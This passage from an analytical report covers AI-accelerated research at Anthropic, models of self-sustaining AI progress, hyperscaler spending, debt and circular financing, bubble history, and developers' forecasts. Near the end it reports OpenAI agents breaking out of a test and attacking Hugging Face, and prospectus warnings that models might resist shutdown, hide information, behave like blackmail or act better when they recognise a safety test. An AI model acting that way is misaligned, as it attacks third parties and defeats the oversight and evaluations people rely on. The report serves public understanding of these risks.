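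| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | Line count |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude's judgement |
| Next research step better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude's judgement |
| AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's models |

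The share of code is the most reliable of these figures. It counts lines merged into Anthropic's codebase and excludes throwaway scripts. But more lines of code don't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude made people about four times as productive, which the company also thinks was somewhat high.

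Anthropic's test of research judgement doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, though Claude's results on it have improved. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen better. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice had been good, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

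The 26% in the September index is the share of the research that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might have the same blind spots as the model that did the work. The rise from under 1% is too large to dismiss, but outsiders can't check how the raters distinguished leading from helping.

Claude does best when the goal is fixed and easy to check. When asked to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speedups in real training.

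In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

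An AI system that speeds up research won't necessarily start a runaway process, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI improves. Cunningham, who works at the testing organisation METR, and his colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress can keep accelerating with no growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if:

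return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For efficiency to triple again in the same time, each index point must raise research productivity by about 15%, because seven such increases roughly triple research effort.

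Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point of AI progress has increased research effort by 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, seven points would not double research effort, so progress would slow unless companies added people or chips. They conclude that AI progress isn't accelerating by itself yet, though they think the gain per point has been rising.

The 9% figure is shaky. Spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 gives about 9% per point. But METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point over the same rise.

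The 15% threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold for each estimate in the paper, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

A 9% gain would be enough under the highest estimate, in which efficiency rises tenfold, but that estimate fits the index poorly. Combined with the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute, a tenfold rise in efficiency should have raised the index by about 25 points a year. A threefold rise should have raised it by about 17, much closer to the actual 15. The threshold is therefore more likely to be near 15% than 7%.

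Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress, but it based this on a forecast and has admitted that it missed earlier accelerations. Even if the forecast is right, progress could double in speed once and then slow again as ideas get harder to find.

Revenue could strengthen the effect, because better models bring in money that buys training compute for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this revenue loop to that of the research loop, so the total can exceed 1 even if neither does alone. At 9% a point, the research loop comes to about 0.6. If revenue triples while the index rises 15 points, the revenue loop adds about 0.5. That brings the total slightly above 1, but this total attributes all the revenue growth to better models, when some of it comes from customers discovering AI.

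Several bottlenecks could weaken the research loop. Experiments need chips, and AI may speed up some parts of model building much more than others. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Overall efficiency would rise by a factor of only 1.8, and could never more than double, however efficient that stage became. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

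AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at the work customers pay for. A company with such AI could widen its technical lead but earn little extra profit.

### What one company would need

Self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't by itself make one company dominant. Suppose two developers have the same staff and chips and cannot copy each other, and the only difference is that the leader's algorithms are 20% more efficient. If the research loop is strong, with each 1% of extra efficiency making a company's further gains 1.5% larger, the leader's advantage grows to 47% by the time the follower has quadrupled its efficiency. If the gains are only 0.5% larger, the advantage shrinks to 10% by the same point.

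In both cases, the follower reaches each level of efficiency the same number of months after the leader. Acceleration makes a six-month lead more valuable without lengthening it. Copying would shorten the lead, so the leader would also have to keep its methods and model parameters secret, which developers have found hard so far.

The delay itself would grow only if the leader turned its better model into resources that the follower can't get. Chips are the most likely candidate. A developer that had already reserved most of the available supply could leave a rival that has equally good algorithms without enough compute to use them.

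## Who pays, and whether revenue can support the spending

Most of the big spenders cannot reserve chips on that scale using only the cash from their operations. For most of the boom, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for their data centres out of profits from shopping, advertising, software and cloud services. By the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded the cash each company generated from its operations.

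### From profits to outside money

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. The table gives it for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | 117.5 | 162.2 | −44.7 |

The Meta figures come from Meta's own results, the Alphabet figures from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and the Amazon figures from Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026).

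Amazon's outflow in the latest quarter appears to have been $33.5 billion. The $42.4 billion outflow that Amazon reported covers twelve months, and is easy to misread because its operations happened to bring in the same amount that quarter. The twelve-month outflow was $7.6 billion in June, so it grew by $34.8 billion in three months. That is consistent with the quarterly figure if Amazon roughly broke even in the quarter that dropped out of the twelve-month window.

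Without a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine, Alphabet's outflow for the quarter would have been $3.9 billion. But the next quarter will probably be worse. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion by December to meet its plan. If operations bring in $47.5 billion, the latest figure with the fine added back, Alphabet will be at least $15 billion short. Analysts expect the outflows to last until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

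Microsoft's operations probably still brought in more cash than the company spent on capex. Its capex, excluding finance leases, was $39.4 billion, and its operations had brought in $45.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Even if operating cash flow had not grown since then, Microsoft would have had nearly $6 billion left over.

Amazon shows how quickly the position changed. It had $47.7 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2024. Over the next two years, its cash from operations grew by half, to $168.3 billion, but its capital spending, after deducting government incentives and proceeds from equipment sales, more than tripled, from $65 billion to $211 billion.

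Lenders filled most of the gap. Freedom Bunker reports that Amazon took on $115.1 billion of new long-term borrowing in the first nine months of 2026, including $48.1 billion in the third quarter. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion. Its quarterly interest bill rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion in a year, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), but that is still only 6% of operating profit. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* (2026) puts Amazon's net debt, including leases, at $157.7 billion, a little less than the cash its operations bring in each year, and calls the borrowing something to monitor more than to worry about. That seems fair for now, though it would no longer be after another year of borrowing at this pace.

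Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling new shares gradually on the stock market. The total was more than four times its cash shortfall, and it already had $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Alphabet did not need the money yet, but it seems to be raising it while investors are willing, ahead of a 2027 budget that it says will be significantly larger. The share sales are a reversal, since Alphabet spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares in 2024.

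Freedom Bunker reports that Microsoft launched a $25 billion bond sale the morning after it published its results. Habertürk's *Meta'nın geliri yüzde 26 arttı* (2026) reports that Meta has arranged for chip makers to buy up to $5 billion of its stock, and that its board has approved a new class of listed, non-voting shares from January 2027. These shares would let Meta raise money or pay staff without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

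Some claims about the debt are exaggerated. Freedom Bunker puts the hyperscalers' "off balance sheet debt" at $3.6 trillion in October. Most of that is probably purchase commitments and leases that have not started, since Alphabet and Meta alone have about $1.9 trillion of these. A company's promise to buy servers next year is a real obligation, but nobody has lent it the money, and it will get servers in return.

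Companies can report a profit while spending more cash than they take in, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its life. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter when its cash flow was negative. If that life is six years, servers bought in 2026 will keep reducing profit until about 2032, even if customers no longer want to use them.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's funding

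Anthropic and OpenAI have never had an older business to fund their AI spending. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Google, Nvidia and five other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of stock alongside the sale.

Anthropic's revenue for January to September was $33.24 billion. Its compute commitments through 2030 average roughly $110 billion a year, against an annual revenue run rate of $81 billion in October. If revenue stayed at October's level and Anthropic honoured every contract, it would be about $29 billion a year short before paying its employees. The suppliers' $26 billion would cover that gap for about eleven months. If revenue doubled again, the commitments would look manageable. Anthropic can also cancel some of them.

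Most of Anthropic's large net loss was an accounting charge, so it is a poorer guide to the company's finances than these numbers. Companies often record such charges before they list their shares. A young company may raise money by issuing notes that later convert into shares, and accounting rules can require it to treat the notes as a debt at their current value. Suppose investors paid $5 billion for notes that would now convert into $20 billion of shares. The company records a $15 billion loss because investors think it is worth more, even though it has paid out no money. When the notes convert, the debt disappears. Operating profit or loss leaves out these revaluations, so it is a better guide to whether revenue from customers covers the costs, but it can include pay in shares, which isn't a cash cost either.

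OpenAI has relied on private funding rounds. In March 2026 it completed one of about $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion of that, $35 billion of it conditional, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and that it might file in the second half of 2026. A listing would give OpenAI access to far more investors and require it to publish the kind of accounts that Anthropic now publishes.

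### How circular finance works

Amazon and Nvidia both invest in OpenAI and sell to it. To see how this affects the accounts, suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, and that chips that sell for $10 billion cost $4 billion to make.

1. The chip maker pays the developer $10 billion in cash and receives new shares.
2. The developer uses the cash to buy $10 billion of chips, or rents them from a cloud company that buys them.
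3. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit.
4. If new investors then value the developer more highly, the chip maker may also report a gain on its shares.

The chip maker has got its $10 billion back, so its net spending is only the $4 billion it took to make the chips. It also holds shares recorded at a cost of $10 billion. If the developer succeeds, this is a very good deal. If the developer fails, the chip maker writes off the $10 billion of shares, which wipes out the $6 billion profit it reported earlier and leaves a real loss of $4 billion.

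Suppliers of expensive machines have long financed their customers. Car makers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. This is ordinary credit when the buyer can repay it from sales to customers who would have bought anyway, but it hides weak demand when the buyer can repay only by raising more money from its suppliers or from investors impressed by its growth.

Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing by 2000. Many of these customers were new telephone companies with few subscribers. Lucent's sales looked strong because it was lending customers the money to buy its products. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost the loans and the future orders.

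Anthropic is in a much better position than Winstar was. Amazon has invested or conditionally promised about $33 billion, and Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion. Even if all of Amazon's investment went back to Amazon, it would cover only 30% of the bill. Google's $43 billion investment would cover 38% of the $114.5 billion Anthropic is due to pay it. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other investors. Customers already pay Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for work unrelated to its suppliers. Some money does circulate between Anthropic and these suppliers, but too little to explain that revenue.

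Changes in the value of their shareholdings can greatly affect the investors' profits. Amazon (2026) reported $62.6 billion of net income for the second quarter, with $53.4 billion of pre-tax income coming from outside its operations, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Its operations earned $27.5 billion. About two thirds of its pre-tax profit that quarter therefore came from a change in the estimated value of investments, which brought in no cash. Amazon (2026) had booked another $16.8 billion of gains on Anthropic in the first quarter. In the third quarter it had no such gain, and its non-operating items turned slightly negative. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the same quarter, partly on SpaceX. Operating profit is a better measure of whether AI pays for itself because it excludes these gains and losses.

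### What the equipment has to earn

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple test of whether AI infrastructure pays for itself. Each year, revenue from AI must satisfy:

AI revenue ≥ capex / L + running costs + r × K

Here L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital tied up in it, and r is the yearly return that shareholders and lenders want. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars a year, for $700 billion of equipment and a 10% return.

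| Useful life | Wear | Return on capital | Needed before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 140 | 70 | 210 |
| 3 years | 233 | 70 | 303 |

Shortening the servers' estimated useful life from five years to three adds $93 billion a year in depreciation. Each company estimates the life of its own servers. Alphabet uses six years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of change in AI.

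The test is a little too strict because it applies a 10% charge to the full $700 billion every year, even though the owner gradually gets its money back. Repaying the capital with 10% interest in equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage, would take $185 billion a year over five years or $281 billion a year over three.

Equal payments are optimistic for another reason: the price of using a model of a given quality keeps falling. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft point out in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) that an owner can keep its return only if its costs fall as fast, but much of its cost is hardware it has already bought. Suppose the income from the $700 billion of equipment falls by 30% a year. To earn 10% a year over five years, the owner needs $313 billion in the first year, and its income would fall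 to $75 billion by the fifth.

Better software can offset this. St. Amant and colleagues looked at one peak hour of traffic on a production service and sorted requests by length, so that short ones no longer waited behind long ones. Sorting alone roughly halved the number of processors needed. A company that can serve twice as many requests on the same chips can halve its price and keep its revenue if customers then buy twice as much. If demand doesn't double, some of its chips will sit idle.

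Electricity is a small part of running costs. At Bank of America's figure of $49 million per megawatt, $700 billion buys about 14.3 gigawatts of data centres. Running them at full power all year would cost about $9 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs, network connections and sales cost more, and developers also pay their researchers.

The $700 billion is roughly one year's spending, and the hyperscalers would need to recover only that if they then stopped buying. But if they spend $700 billion every year and the equipment lasts five years, by the fifth year they will own five years' worth of purchases. That equipment will lose $700 billion of value a year, and a 10% return on the $2.1 trillion still invested in it would add $210 billion. The hyperscalers would therefore need $910 billion of revenue a year before running costs, more than four times what a single year's purchases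 would require. If only three quarters of the capex is for AI, the revenue needed from AI falls to about $680 billion, because customers for ordinary cloud services would pay for the rest.

### What customers pay, and what they gain

Adding up the AI revenue that companies report gives at best a rough total. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion in October, and Microsoft's AI products had a run rate of $37 billion in the spring. Amazon said in July that its AI cloud services and its chip business each had a run rate above $25 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). These figures add up to about $168 billion, but the sum counts some money twice, because Anthropic rents Amazon's chips and sells Claude through Amazon, and it leaves out OpenAI and Google.

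Revenue of that size could nearly support one year's purchases under the five-year test, before running costs, but not five years' purchases. AI revenue would have to grow by about 40% a year to get from $168 billion to $910 billion in five years. It has been growing faster than that, but fast growth almost always slows as a business gets bigger.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take it from today's run rate of $184 billion to about $360 billion. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that he also says AWS could reach a trillion dollars in as little as five years, which would require 40% growth every year. Jassy can see his order book and outsiders can't, so his forecast for 2027 deserves some weight, but the five-year forecast is little more than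 an extrapolation.

The cloud companies' profits are the best evidence so far that the spending is paying off. AWS's operating profit was $17.8 billion in the third quarter, up $6.4 billion from a year earlier, and Google Cloud's was $11.1 billion, up $7.5 billion. Annualized, the combined increase is $56 billion after running costs and depreciation. Amazon and Alphabet spent about $370 billion on capex over those twelve months, so the extra profit equals 15% of that spending, above a 10% return.

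This calculation overstates the cloud businesses' returns because servers installed in September have hardly begun to reduce profit and Google's figures include one-off sales of its own chips. However, the $370 billion also includes warehouses and equipment for Google's search engine, which the cloud businesses don't need. A larger doubt is that some of the biggest customers are AI developers that pay partly with investors' money, so a good return for AWS may depend on those investors accepting a bad one. Hargreaves Lansdown says that Amazon's orders come from a wide mix of customers rather than a handful of AI laboratories, which is encouraging, but OpenAI alone accounted for a large share of Microsoft's backlog.

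Eventually the money has to come from people and businesses who gain more from AI than they pay for it. The $210 billion equals $2,400 a year from each of 87.5 million people. For a worker who costs an employer $80,000 a year, a 3% gain in productivity would cover that fee. OpenAI's Greg Brockman estimated in mid-2026 that 10 or 20 million people used AI agents, so the number of users would have to grow several times over, or each would have to pay much more, as heavy users of coding agents already do.

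Individual studies find gains well above 3%. Wang and Chen review experiments in which ChatGPT made professional writers faster and better, and an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff. Noy and Zhang's 2023 study found that writers took about 40% less time, and the published customer-support results show a rise in output of about 15%. The gains were largest for inexperienced workers. In another experiment, AI helped management consultants with tasks it could do well but made them worse at a task just beyond its ability. All of these experiments tested models that are now years old, so they probably understate what current systems can do on the same tasks.

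The gains are harder to find in company accounts. Wang and Chen cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which most companies used AI but struggled to move from trials to results across the business, and a 2026 PwC study in which a minority of well-organised companies got most of the returns. This would fit an early stage of adoption. Companies had to rearrange their factories before electric motors greatly raised productivity, and that took decades. Spending on servers that last five years has to pay off much sooner.

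In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the most cautious estimates, that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. In an economy of $32 trillion, that is about $211 billion a year, almost exactly what $700 billion of equipment needs to earn each year before running costs. If he were right, suppliers would have to capture all of the benefit to American users just to pay for a single year's purchases. He based the estimate on what AI could do in 2023, and the rapid growth in customers' spending since then suggests that it is too low. But a large benefit to users doesn't guarantee large profits for suppliers, because competition may leave most of the benefit with users.

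### The case for a bubble and the case against

Economists define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify. By that definition, even a useful technology or a profitable company can be in a bubble.

People who see a bubble in AI can point to how the companies depend on one another. Suppose revenue at the developers grows by 10% next year instead of doubling. They cancel what compute they can and delay the rest. The cloud companies' backlogs shrink, so they order fewer chips. Chip makers' profits fall, and so does the value of everyone's stakes in the developers, which leaves suppliers with less money and less reason to invest in the next funding round. The developers then have to cut again. Each company had looked safe because the next one in the chain was growing. Wang and Chen add that customers often order more than they need during a shortage to make sure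 they get something, then drop the extra orders as soon as supply improves. The spending also relies more on borrowing each quarter, and nervous lenders can end a boom long before customers do. St. Amant and colleagues think investors may already be close to the most risk they will accept.

The case against calling this a bubble starts with revenue. AWS and Google Cloud are already making profits, whereas investors in a classic bubble pay for profits that may come one day. Their sales grew 39% and 103% respectively in a year, and customers are still waiting for capacity. The largest spenders entered the boom with little debt and enormous profits from other businesses. Amazon's shares trade at about 22 times expected earnings, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, which is an ordinary price for a company growing this fast. At the height of the internet bubble, investors paid more than 100 times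 earnings for Cisco, the leading supplier of network equipment. Unlike before the housing crash of 2008, ordinary households haven't borrowed to join in.

A low price relative to earnings is less reassuring, though, if the earnings depend on the boom. Chip makers have very high profit margins because chips are scarce. If earnings halve next year, a share priced at 22 times this year's earnings is priced at 44 times next year's.

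Wang and Chen argue against asking whether "AI" as a whole is a bubble, because chips, cloud services, models and applications have different economics. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with local bubbles, most likely among highly valued private developers, applications with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They wrote in May 2026, before the latest surge in both borrowing and cloud revenue, which people on either side of the bubble debate could cite as support.

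Their conclusion seems right, and the payback test shows where the weak points are. Equipment that Amazon or Google has already installed and rented out is earning a decent return. Capacity due in 2028 and beyond depends on revenue that does not yet exist, and several of the companies that promised to pay for it could not do so today. A boom of this kind can also end badly for investors even if nobody was foolish. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), cited by Wang and Chen, studied industries whose share prices had doubled relative to the market within two years. About half then crashed, but the average return afterwards was not especially low because the other half kept rising.

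### What survived the railway and telecoms crashes

In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investors could buy a share by paying a small deposit and promising the rest when the company asked for it. Parliament approved 263 new railway companies in 1846 alone. When the companies began construction and called in the money, many shareholders had promised more than they had. They sold whatever they could, and railway shares fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850. The companies never built about a third of the approved lines, but they laid thousands of miles of track that became the core of a network Britain still uses. Passengers and manufacturers benefited for generations, but the shareholders never recovered their losses.

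Anthropic and OpenAI have signed agreements that resemble a deposit followed by a long obligation. In both cases, people promised payments in a year when hopes were high, and those payments came due in years when money was harder to find.

American railways relied more on bonds, so lenders suffered as well. By 1894, a year after a financial panic, bankrupt companies controlled about a quarter of the country's track. Court-appointed managers kept most of the trains running while they cut the debts and handed the reorganised companies to new owners.

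Telecoms repeated the pattern faster. Global Crossing laid fibre-optic cable under the oceans and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. In 2003 ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought control of it for $250 million. The new owner could profit at prices that would have ruined the network's builders, and the cheap connections helped online video and cloud computing grow. Supplying the network builders didn't protect Lucent, whose shares lost about 99% of their value between late 1999 and late 2002.

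In both cases the tracks and cables outlasted their first owners, and customers benefited. Much less of the spending on AI data centres would last. By Bank of America's breakdown, servers, networking and other computing equipment make up about 78% of the cost. Only the remaining 22% goes to things that might last for decades, like power supply and cooling. That would be about $160 billion of $730 billion spent in 2026. If demand took four years to recover, as it did for fibre in some places, servers with a six-year life would by then have used up two thirds of it.

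Some of the rest would survive in other forms. Grid connections and permits can take years to obtain, so a half-empty data centre with a power supply would attract buyers. A trained model doesn't wear out, though newer ones become better. A crash would also make chips cheap for universities and small companies that can't afford them now. The technology would almost certainly survive, as railways and the internet did, but a smaller share of the money spent would still be useful afterwards than in those booms.

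### Who would lose now

Shareholders take the first losses, and they have begun to react. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after it reported its third-quarter results, their worst one-day percentage fall ever, according to CNA. Amazon's shares dropped sharply in after-hours trading that evening. Yet both companies could survive losing everything they spent on AI in 2026. Shareholders in the developers have far less protection. Anthropic's new public shareholders cannot control how much it commits to spend, because the founders keep the majority of votes on most matters.

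Lenders to the largest companies face little risk because they can be repaid from profits on shopping, advertising and office software, but lenders to a data centre whose only tenant is an AI developer depend on that developer's revenue. Companies have tried to make such loans safer by having a financially stronger company provide guarantees. Broadcom guarantees the debt used to buy chips for Anthropic, and Meta has guaranteed its Louisiana partners part of the buildings' value if it leaves early. These guarantees help get the projects built, but they move the risk to the guarantor, and Broadcom's investors may not realise how much they now carry.

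Suppliers that invest in their own customers could lose in several ways at once. In a downturn, Nvidia would sell fewer chips at lower prices while its shares in its customers lost value. If a cloud company's tenant went bankrupt, the company would be left with unpaid bills, empty data centres and a stake worth much less than before. Such investments add to a supplier's risk instead of spreading it, because they tend to lose value when its sales fall.

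The public is already involved, mostly not by choice. Anyone with a pension or an index fund owns shares in these companies, and insurers and pension funds buy their bonds. A 2025 US tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, so the Treasury collects less tax now and will recover it only if the companies earn enough later. Electricity customers face a more local risk, because utilities build power stations and lines for new data centres, and other customers may have to pay for this infrastructure if a data centre closes early. Ohio's regulator responded in 2025 by making new large data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

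No government has promised to rescue an AI developer. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sam Altman said that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. That position is easy to hold while money is plentiful, but if a leading developer ran out of cash, a government that regards AI as essential to national security might rescue it. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge too little interest for the risk.

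## What the developers say the technology will lead to

The lenders, shareholders and taxpayers who carry these risks can read about what the companies hope to build. Chief executives have published long essays about it, and Anthropic has described it in a prospectus. These statements carry different weight. Dario Amodei's claim that very powerful AI is a year or two away is a forecast, so events can prove it wrong. Meta's promise to give everyone a superintelligence is an aim with no date. A risk in a prospectus is a legal disclosure, required if investors would want to know about it, whether or not the company expects it to happen. Some statements also advertise products the company already sells.

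### Anthropic's forecasts

Amodei expects what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. His shorthand for this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, described how much good such a system could do. He predicted that it would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. The tenfold speedup is his guess at what a huge supply of excellent researchers would achieve. He didn't predict a larger one because experiments on cells, animals and patients take time, however clever the experimenter. In extracts published by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, Amodei admits that he had no rigorous method for making his list of likely advances and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

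His dates have become firmer since. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Adding five to ten years for the biology gives 2032 to 2038. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years (2031 to 2036). The two ranges roughly agree, but both also depend on regulators. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, so a cure that AI found in 2028 would reach patients around 2036 under today's rules. He wants agencies to start accepting simulations in place of some slow experiments.

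Amodei expects the dangers to come from the same abilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he borrowed a question from the film *Contact*, whose heroine wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its own technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his view that AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Lockwood quotes him as writing that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

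In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not say how likely this was.

Big Technology (2025) reported his prediction that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. In his June 2026 essay, he suggests that governments could provide insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job and tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs. He thinks that if demand for human labour falls permanently, a significant part of the workforce will need long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

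Supporting a quarter of America's roughly 170 million workers at $30,000 a year would cost about $1.3 trillion, or 16 times Anthropic's revenue run rate in October. Taxing today's AI companies couldn't raise that much, so the plan works only if AI makes the whole economy much richer, as Amodei expects. He is also optimistic that people could live purposeful lives alongside AI that is better than them at everything, but he says society must work out how, because policy can't settle it directly.

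### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made even larger claims in the draft prospectus for its share sale. It argued that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* adds that the company expects AI to help cure diseases such as cancer. These forecasts have no dates, and they also help Anthropic sell its shares.

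In the same document, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It was most worried about people misusing, copying or weaponising AI systems, or letting them act with a high degree of autonomy. It told investors that its models might resist being shut down, hide information, or behave in ways that resemble blackmail. It also admitted that a model that recognises one of its safety tests may behave better than it would in normal use. Even the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to the passages CBS News quoted.

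American securities rules explain much of this candour. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the material risks of buying them, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Buyers can sue over a false statement or a serious omission. The law protects honest forecasts by companies that are already public, but not those made in a first sale of shares. A company faces little penalty for listing too many risks, unless it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

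Anthropic's lawyers would have found it hard to leave the risk of extinction out of the filing. Amodei had said publicly in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and omitting the risk would have exposed the company to lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what the company believes. The rules also don't require companies to give a probability, so investors learn more about the size of the risk from Amodei's remark than from the filing.

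Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages (28%) to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX devoted 38 of 277 pages (14%). But thezvi read Anthropic's filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats controlling its models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

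He also jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors may not mind this risk, because nobody can make money by avoiding an investment that fails only when every other investment fails too. A warning about extinction may therefore hurt the share price less than a warning about losing one large customer.

The prospectus gives less detail on how society would adapt. Anthropic expects economic disruption of the kind earlier technologies caused, "but greater in magnitude". Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's answer is to study the problem, with an index of how people use Claude, economic models and $200 million for work with governments. The $200 million is less than one day's revenue at October's run rate. The company's official purpose is to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help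 humanity* (2026) counted 42 mentions of this "Company Purpose" in the filing. However, Anthropic told investors that it can't assure them it will achieve this purpose.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might "totally fail" to meet it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described this researcher as a system that can deliver large research projects on its own. He also thought that superintelligence might be less than a decade away.

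An automated researcher wouldn't necessarily start recursive self-improvement, because it might complete a project that people chose and then wait for the next one. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He wrote that doing ten years of research in one year, or one month, would greatly change the rate of progress.

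His date for superintelligence is vaguer. In September 2024 he wrote that it might arrive in "a few thousand days", and three thousand days from then would be December 2032. He has a two-step plan for the period after that. Developers should first make sure that AI reliably does what people really want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

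Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks the world will get rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the risks of superintelligent systems were potentially catastrophic and that nobody should deploy them without being able to control them. It didn't explain who would decide whether a developer had that control.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft

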